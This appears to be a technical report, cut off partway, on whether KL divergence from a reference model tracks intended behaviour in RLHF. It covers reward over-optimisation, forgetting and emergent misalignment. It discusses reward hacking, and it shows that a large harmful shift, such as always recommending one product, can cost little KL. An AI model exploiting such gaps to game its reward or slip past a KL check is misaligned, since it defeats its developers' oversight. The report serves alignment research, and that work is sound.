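# Whether KL divergence from a reference model measures distance from intended behaviour

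## What is the KL penalty, and what would it have to measure?

The KL penalty is a term in the objective for training a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the model's score as its responses become statistically different from those of a fixed reference model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Developers add the penalty because the reward they train on is imperfect, and they hope that a model that stays near the reference will also stay near what they wanted. In doing so, they treat divergence from the reference model as a measure of distance from the intended behaviour, which nobody has written down.

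The KL penalty is usually applied in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far, and these probabilities determine how likely it is to give each possible response to a prompt. RLHF changes that distribution over responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using the recipe that was the accepted one when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 10,000 examples of good answers, mostly written by people, to produce the supervised fine-tuned model. It then used human comparisons between pairs of responses, on 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000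 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted probability towards the responses that scored well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They call the reward model's score a proxy reward because it stands in for a true reward that no one observes.

In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

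where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ a response that the policy writes, $r$ the proxy reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ is an exchange rate between reward and divergence: a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The reference is most often the supervised fine-tuned model, though some developers use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The formula stays the same when an automatic check of correctness replaces the reward model, as in much training on mathematics and code; *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that only the source of $r$ differs.

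This remains the standard choice. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise KL from a reference policy on the model's own samples, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) takes the same penalty as the practical default before it turns to alternatives. (Some recipes drop the penalty, as in a run with $\beta=0$ that *Lecture 10* on the website of Lambert's book displays, and others periodically reset the reference, which by the asymptotic argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) amounts to lowering $\beta$.)

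Researchers have given several reasons for using the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted it to keep the policy's output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on continuing a text in a given style, the penalty also helped define the task, since people judged the style and the KL term was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, gave one reason, which was to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preventing reward hacking, preserving diversity, and making the optimisation problem well-posed.

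These jobs require different things of the reference model. Keeping the policy's text varied and coherent requires only that the reference write varied, coherent text. Preventing reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward while the true reward falls below the reference model's, requires that the designers could accept responses that resemble the reference's. Only this second job requires KL to be informative about intended behaviour.

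### Nats, and why the order of the arguments matters

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

To compute the KL divergence, one draws responses from $P$, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 1 nat means that samples from $P$ are, in geometric mean, about 2.7 times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

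*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) offers a helpful way to interpret KL divergence. Suppose an observer sees a series of actions and tries to work out whether the policy or the reference model produced them. If the policy did, KL divergence is the expected amount of evidence the observer will gather for that conclusion (in the paper's definition, under whichever observations from the environment make that amount largest). KL divergence therefore measures how easily the two can be told apart, and its definition contains no term for whether the difference between them is beneficial, disastrous or as minor as a change in punctuation.

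A two-outcome case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a user sends a vague request and the model either answers outright or asks a clarifying question first. The reference model answers outright 90% of the time and asks 10% of the time. Training produces a policy that does each half the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.294+0.805=0.511\text{ nats},$$

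whereas with the arguments swapped

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{policy})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

The gap widens as the policy approaches certainty:

| How often the policy asks first | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ policy), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 | infinite |
| 10% (same as the reference) | 0 | 0 |
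| 50% | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 2.303 | infinite |

Suppose the reference asks one time in ten and the policy never asks. KL(policy ‖ reference), which averages the log-ratio over the policy's own samples, is about a tenth of a nat, because the policy never produces the missing response and so the log-ratio for that response never enters the average. KL(reference ‖ policy), which averages over the reference's samples, is infinite. However, KL(policy ‖ reference) becomes infinite if the policy produces anything to which the reference gives probability zero. The usual contrast between "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" divergences comes from this asymmetry.

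RLHF normally penalises KL(policy ‖ reference), which most of the field calls reverse KL, while forward KL is KL(reference ‖ policy). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for the opposite order, so it is safer to check the order of the arguments. Practitioners also speak of "KL distance", which Lambert explains is a colloquialism. KL is not a true distance because it is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B.

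### The policy that the objective favours

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and write the KL term out as an average over the policy's samples. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

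The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and the whole objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and KL is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments coincide. The best policy is therefore $\pi^{*}$: the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and then rescaled. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

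If the proxy reward in the vague-request example is 1 for a clarifying question and 0 for an outright answer, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ asks a question 23% of the time, at a KL of 0.07 nats from the reference. With $\beta=0.5$ it asks 45% of the time (0.41 nats), and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9% of the time (2.30 nats). The reward is the same in all three cases, so these differences come entirely from $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty.

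The formula also determines the relative odds of any two responses to the same prompt. The ratio of their probabilities under $\pi^{*}$ equals their ratio under the reference times $\exp\big((r_1-r_2)/\beta\big)$. So if the reward model gives a good response and a bad one the same proxy reward, their relative odds under the optimal policy are the same as under the reference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. They point out that without the penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or on the few that tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse, and cite signs of it, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in work on translation, summarisation, dialogue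 and code. They argue that a full distribution carries usable information about the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor, though they concede there is a case for wanting only the best output in a task such as translation.

With the penalty, the reference model plays the part of a prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ that of evidence, and $\pi^{*}$ is the posterior. Their appendix makes the analogy exact. Let $O$ be an event with probability $\exp(r(y))$ given response $y$; this requires rewards of zero or less, a mild condition for bounded rewards, since subtracting a constant from all of them leaves $\pi^{*}$ unchanged. If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that $y$ is inoffensive, then $O$ is the event of being inoffensive, and Bayes' rule gives

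$$p(y\mid O)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y))}{p(O)},$$

which is $\pi^{*}$ with $\beta=1$. Training then amounts to an approximate search for the reference model's own distribution, conditioned on inoffensiveness. A strict rule against swearing is an even simpler case: responses with a curse word get probability zero, and all the others keep their relative probabilities.

This account explains well why the penalised objective preserves fluency and variety, but it gives less support to the idea that KL measures distance from what designers want. A prior is where an update starts, and informative evidence ought to move it. On the Bayesian reading, KL(policy ‖ reference) is the size of the update, so a large value could mean that the model learned a great deal from the reward or that the reward led it badly astray. The exponential of an arbitrary reward also need not be the probability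 of anything, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* uses the term "pseudo-likelihood" and describes a generalised Bayes update. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that reward models are proxies with exploitable errors. A policy could therefore match its target posterior exactly even if that posterior is the wrong one.

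### From tokens to whole responses

Language models write one token at a time, and KL decomposes accordingly. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-ratio for a response is a sum of log-ratios for tokens. Averaging over the policy's samples gives the chain rule, in the form that Tang and Munos state:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

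where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and the prompt is left implicit. The KL of a response is the expected sum of its per-token KLs. An average of 0.01 nats per token sounds negligible, but over 500 tokens it comes to 5 nats. Papers report both kinds of figure, and a comparison between them means little without the length of the responses. A KL budget is an allowance for the total over a whole response or episode. Note too that the average runs over the beginnings of responses that the policy itself writes. How the two models would continue some text that the policy never produces has no effect on the sum.

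Developers estimate KL from samples. The policy generates a response, and both models compute the log-probability of each token in it. The penalty at each token is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probabilities. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token. Ziegler and colleagues either fixed $\beta$ or adjusted it during training to hold KL at a chosen value.

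The penalty implemented in code can differ from the one in the formula. Tang and Munos examined what happens when a KL estimate is put into the loss function and differentiated. For the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the term adds noise without restraining the policy. A popular lower-variance estimate does restrain the policy, but in the single-step case its gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), and training converges to a different optimum from $\pi^{*}$. They find such loss designs in several open-source projects and published algorithms. A logged KL value can be accurate even when the training signal derived from it is wrong, and a statement that a model "was trained with a KL penalty" doesn't establish how the penalty restrained the model, or whether it did.

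### Four distributions, one of which is the target

Much of the penalty's appeal comes from conflating four distributions over responses. The policy is the model being trained. The reference model is the fixed model from which the penalty measures divergence. The trusted policy is the demonstrator whose behaviour the reference model learned to imitate, such as careful people writing example answers. Intended behaviour is the distribution of responses that the designers would want.

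Cohen and colleagues distinguish the reference policy from the trusted policy. They ask how confident one can be that KL(policy ‖ trusted policy) is small when the penalty has made only KL(policy ‖ reference) small and the reference only approximates the people it imitates. By "trusted" they mean that these demonstrators reliably avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they are trustworthy in every respect. A demonstrator can meet that standard and still be ignorant, brusque or wrong about the task, so the trusted policy and intended behaviour need separate names.

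The reference can be even further from intended behaviour when it comes straight from pretraining on web text. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) defines alignment as the problem of specifying an objective that represents the designers' intended goal. He observes that imitating internet text is misaligned in this sense, because the text contains insults, private information and falsehoods that people would prefer a model not to reproduce. Fine-tuning on demonstrations narrows the gap, but nobody can directly measure by how much. Nor is it clear that intended behaviour is a single distribution, since Korbak and colleagues report that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons.

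The penalty is measured from a reference model largely because this is feasible. Estimating KL(policy ‖ $Q$) requires the probability that $Q$ gives to each response the policy writes, and a reference model computes that probability in one pass over the text. Human demonstrators can be paid to write sample responses, but they can't provide the probabilities. For intended behaviour itself, neither samples nor probabilities are available.

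This report examines the assumption that a small KL(policy ‖ reference) implies that the policy is close to intended behaviour. For this to hold, a small KL must rule out any change in behaviour that the designers would consider large. The reference model's own behaviour must also be close to what they intended, or staying close to it is of little use.

Accurately measuring distance from the reference doesn't help if the reference itself differs from intended behaviour, as the vague request shows. Suppose that careful demonstrators ask a clarifying question 20% of the time, that imperfect imitation leaves the reference at 10%, and that the designers, had they thought it through, would want 50%. A policy that asks half the time, as the designers would want, is 0.511 nats from the reference, nearly five times as far as a policy that never asks, which is 0.105 nats away.

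## Does KL from the reference predict when behaviour gets worse?

If behaviour reliably starts to get worse at a known KL from the reference, developers can stop training before that point, even if KL isn't the same as distance from intended behaviour. Most of the evidence for using KL this way comes from experiments that plot reward against KL during training.

### Reward and the square root of KL

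An early regularity came from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For much of training, the reward model's score rose in a roughly straight line against the square root of KL(policy ‖ reference). They explain this with a series expansion. Close to the reference, a small change in the policy's probabilities changes the expected reward in proportion to its size. KL is at its minimum there, so it grows with the square of the change, and reward therefore grows with the square root of KL. The exponential tilt supplies the constant. If the reward has variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference, a weak tilt gives

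$$\text{reward gain}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\text{reward gain}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first nat buys as much reward as the next three together.

All of this concerns the proxy reward. To see whether the gains were real, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation. The check is only partial, as the researchers say, because the two reward models may share errors.

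The KL penalty had little effect on these results. Its coefficient was 0.001 and KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than about 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought it might be completely unnecessary.

They also describe an earlier policy that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A single KL figure averaged over both kinds of prompt could not have shown that the policy should move closer to the reference on harmlessness prompts and further from it on helpfulness prompts.

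### Where the true reward peaks

Finding the point at which behaviour gets worse requires an observable true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They called its score the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

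They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ has a KL of $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the reference's average gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted were

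$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it held when they then ran an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

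The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, or four times the KL. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that value, or about 7.4 times the KL. So if the fitted curves still hold that far out, a policy's true reward peaks long before it falls below the reference model's.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, gold reward would always increase with proxy reward, only more slowly. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy's responses leaving the distribution on which the reward model was trained. (Heavy-tailed errors in the reward are another possible cause.) Their explanation supports one of the original reasons for the KL penalty, which was to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. On this account, KL indicates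 how much the reward model can still be trusted, which is narrower than closeness to intended behaviour.

Some of this may not be due to KL itself. Gao and colleagues report that KL rises steadily during RL training, so within a single run, a plot against training steps would also show gold reward rising and then falling. Agreement between separate runs is more informative. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, even though the larger one had less to gain. With larger proxy reward models, however, $\beta$ was smaller, so gold reward peaked at a higher KL.

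*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in algorithms that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The RL formula, fitted to win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ did about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for a rise and fall in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ than for the formula's logarithm. Correcting for response length changed the win rates at a given KL but didn't stop the over-optimisation.

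### How much KL the preference data can support

If the peak depends on the reward model, it should also depend on the data behind the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant, the reference picks among them without regard to reward, and the policy may use $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. Its gain in gold reward is then at most

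$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL half of the proof uses a standard inequality, which bounds the average of a quantity $f$ under a distribution $P$ by $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Taking $f$ to be $t$ times the reward's deviation from its mean under $Q$ gives a gain of at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $t$ to minimise this bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data half, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

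They then repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variance.

In practice, the KL budget should grow slowly, with $\log(pM)$. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. A KL of 10 nats might therefore be sensible with one preference dataset and excessive with another, even if the reference, the policy's size and the designers' intentions are the same.

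Because rewards are normally distributed and therefore symmetric, the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound also applies to losses, so a policy at $K$ nats can lose at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ of gold reward. In this model, KL limits the size of the change in gold reward but doesn't determine its direction, which depends on what the policy has learned about the reward.

### The same KL, reached in different ways

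Gao and colleagues found that RL and best-of-$n$ gave different gold rewards at equal KL, with RL needing far more KL both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. They explain that best-of-$n$ searches close to the reference, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while each RL step modifies the policy from the previous step, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak.

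*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which did most to establish KL as the horizontal axis for plotting over-optimisation, concludes that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". It adds that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

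Their experiment with the KL penalty gives a reason to doubt current practice. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that gold reward depended only on the KL a policy had reached, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, but stopping an unpenalised run earlier could have done the same. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Others have since tried different penalties, such as one based on the chi-squared divergence.

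### KL and forgetting

Behaviour can also get worse outside the training task, when a model loses abilities that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or RL with no explicit KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, and KL on prompts from the new task.

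At equal performance on the new task, RL forgot less, and it had also moved less in KL. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across the language-model runs. It explained 96% in a toy problem, where a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and the researchers tested what it had forgotten about images of clothing. In the toy problem they compared several possible predictors:

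| Measured change | Variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(reference ‖ policy) | 96% |
| KL(policy ‖ reference) | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Weights, by three measures | 34–58% |
| Internal activations, by two measures | 52–55% |

The correlation holds across both training methods, since RL and supervised runs fell on the same curve. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an intervention on the toy task. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image, so many distributions of answers solve the task perfectly. They calculated which of these has the smallest KL from the original network and fine-tuned on it. The resulting model forgot less than the RL models did. They say they have no mechanistic explanation for the link and haven't tested it at frontier scale.

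In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, however, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) later used the same model on science questions and found that their RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised one despite a larger KL from the original. They suggest that the survival of internal circuits may matter more. At the end of training, the RL model retained 72.5% of the attention heads in the original circuit and the supervised model 59.0%. The evidence against the law is limited because they studied one model, started RL from the supervised model rather than the original, and measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Still, the result shows that a model with a larger KL can forget less in a setting close to the one where the law was found.

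A low KL after training is also no evidence that a KL penalty produced it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared RL with and without a KL penalty on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the penalty barely changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. They attribute RL's advantage to training on responses the model has just written (on-policy data).

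Forgetting is a favourable test for KL because forgetting is measured against the reference model's own abilities. The result is relevant to intended behaviour only to the extent that the designers want the model to keep those abilities.

### Penalties against unwanted generalisation

Sometimes the reference is clearly better than what training would produce. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Another defence mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, chosen for answers that misaligned models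 find much less probable than the aligned model does. They also wanted the narrow training to succeed, because a defence should leave customers free to customise a model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions: no defence | KL penalty | Selected data | Narrow domain: no defence | KL penalty | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
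| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment in every case, and models trained with it gave far fewer incoherent answers than those trained on the selected data. But it also suppressed the narrow behaviour that the training data was meant to teach, while training on the selected data left that behaviour intact. A penalty on changes in internal activations had almost no effect, which fits with how poorly activations predicted forgetting. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

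The KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra exercises in which the arithmetic operators swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of them, depending on the level, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty solved 0% or 1%. Swapping the operators makes the right answers very improbable under the reference, so the penalty discouraged them just as it discouraged harmful answers. On questions in Faroese, chosen as a realistic case of unfamiliar material, accuracy rose with the penalty from 41.6% to 44.6%. In an RL run on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 90.7% to 87.7%. Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge that how often the penalty blocks useful learning in practice remains an open question.

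Clark, Martin and Mahowald (October 2026) studied a milder kind of drift in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They used RL with a length penalty to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many of the sentences have a longer and a shorter version, for instance with or without an optional "that", and people use both depending on context.

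Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model almost always choose the short version, over 98% of the time for the two "that" constructions in training. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, its preference for the short version rose more gradually as the length penalty grew. With neither penalty, the model chose the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed.

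The formula for the optimal policy accounts for all three results. With $\beta=0.04$, a reward difference of 0.1 between two correct versions multiplies their odds by about 12, which turns an even choice into 92% to 8%. The RL algorithm rescales rewards, so the exact numbers would differ in practice. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy always picks the version with the higher reward, however small the difference, and if the rewards are equal, the objective doesn't determine the choice. The KL penalty here preserved human-like variation, which the reward ignored and readers probably value, but a stronger pressure for brevity could still remove it.

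### What a curve from one setup licenses

A developer who has measured true reward against KL for one algorithm, reward model, preference dataset and reference can reasonably expect true reward in a similar run to peak at a similar KL, and can reasonably stop training there. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this estimate would still hold for a policy of a different size, but they don't suggest that it would hold for a different algorithm or reward model. The analysis by Aouad and colleagues implies that it also may not hold for a different amount of preference data.

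The curve describes the policies that a particular training process produced as it moved the model away from the reference. Other policies at the same KL may behave quite differently, so the developer also can't treat a low KL as a sign of good behaviour. Using KL as a constraint changes which policies training produces, too. In the one experiment that compared proxy and gold reward with and without a KL penalty, the penalty made the proxy more misleading at a given KL.

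The gold reward also differs from intended behaviour. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because a synthetic judge leaves out the errors that arise when labels differ from what people actually want, for example when labellers choose answers that only appear to match their intent. A developer who wants to locate the peak in real preferences has to ask people to compare checkpoints from the run, as Bai and colleagues did with crowdworkers, whose ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions. With such comparisons, the developer can see directly whether behaviour has got worse, and KL is mainly useful for deciding when to collect the next batch.

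## How can a large change in behaviour cost little KL, and a trivial one a lot?

Suppose a reference model recommends one particular brand of painkiller in 1% of its responses to questions about headaches, and training produces a policy that recommends it every time. Users would notice the change, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be as low as 4.6 nats, less than the 5.9 nats of best-of-$n$ sampling with $n=1{,}000$. The minimum is the same for any behaviour that goes from 1% to 100% of responses, harmless or not, because it depends only on how often the behaviour occurs.

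### The price of an event

Let $A$ be the set of responses that show the behaviour. The reference's response falls in $A$ with probability $p$, and the policy's with probability $a$. Sorting the terms of the KL sum by whether the response is in $A$ gives an exact split:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}}_{\text{price of the event}}+a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{A}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},A})+(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar A}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},\bar A}).$$

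Here $\pi_A$ is the distribution of the policy's responses given that they show the behaviour, $\pi_{\bar A}$ is their distribution given that they don't, and the reference's versions are defined similarly. The last two terms are KL divergences with non-negative weights, so they can't be negative. The total is therefore at least as large as the remaining term, which compares the probability of the behaviour under the policy and the reference. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive the same bound from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that transforming data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The transformation here replaces each response with a yes or a no.

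A policy can always attain the floor by keeping the reference's relative probabilities among the responses in $A$ and among those outside $A$, and changing only the total probability of each group. The last two terms are then zero.

The optimum of KL-penalised training is exactly this policy whenever the reward depends only on whether the behaviour occurs, because weighting the reference model's probabilities by an exponential function of reward preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded responses. A flaw in the reward that favours one broad behaviour can therefore make that behaviour more common with the smallest KL divergence possible for that increase.

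Making the behaviour certain takes $\log(1/p)$ nats of KL, where $p$ is its probability under the reference, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes only 2.3 nats more. At $p$ = 1%, the KL is 4.6 nats, which averages about 0.009 nats per token over a 500-token response. All of it can fall on one token, though. Suppose the reference opens with the brand's name 1% of the time and, once it has done so, goes on to recommend the product. A policy that always opens with the name diverges by 4.6 nats on the first token. It can then copy the reference for the other 499 and still recommend the product.

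### Changes confined to a few prompts

The training objective averages KL over prompts. Developers sometimes limit KL instead of penalising it, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formulates that limit as a limit on the average too. If questions about headaches make up 1% of the training prompts and the policy matches the reference on all the others, the average KL is 0.046 nats per response, or less than a ten-thousandth of a nat per token.

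Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 1% to about 5% on every prompt also gives an average KL of 0.046 nats. A developer who looks only at the average can't distinguish this mild general drift from a complete change in the policy's answers to a particular kind of question. Plotting KL for each prompt would separate the two cases, but the penalty itself acts on the average.

The weights in the average also come from the training set. If 30% of real users' questions are about headaches, the same policy has an average KL of 1.4 nats in deployment. A type of prompt that never appears in training has zero weight, so the penalty does not directly restrain how the policy responds to it. The penalty on other prompts may restrain those responses indirectly through shared parameters, but the definition of KL does not guarantee that.

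Cohen and colleagues avoid this dilution in their theoretical work by taking the maximum KL over everything the model might observe. If the user's question counts as one of those observations, the headache policy's KL is the full 4.6 nats, however rare the question is. The maximum better fits the idea of a safety limit, but it is much harder to compute, because someone has to find the prompt on which the two models differ most.

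### Expensive rewording

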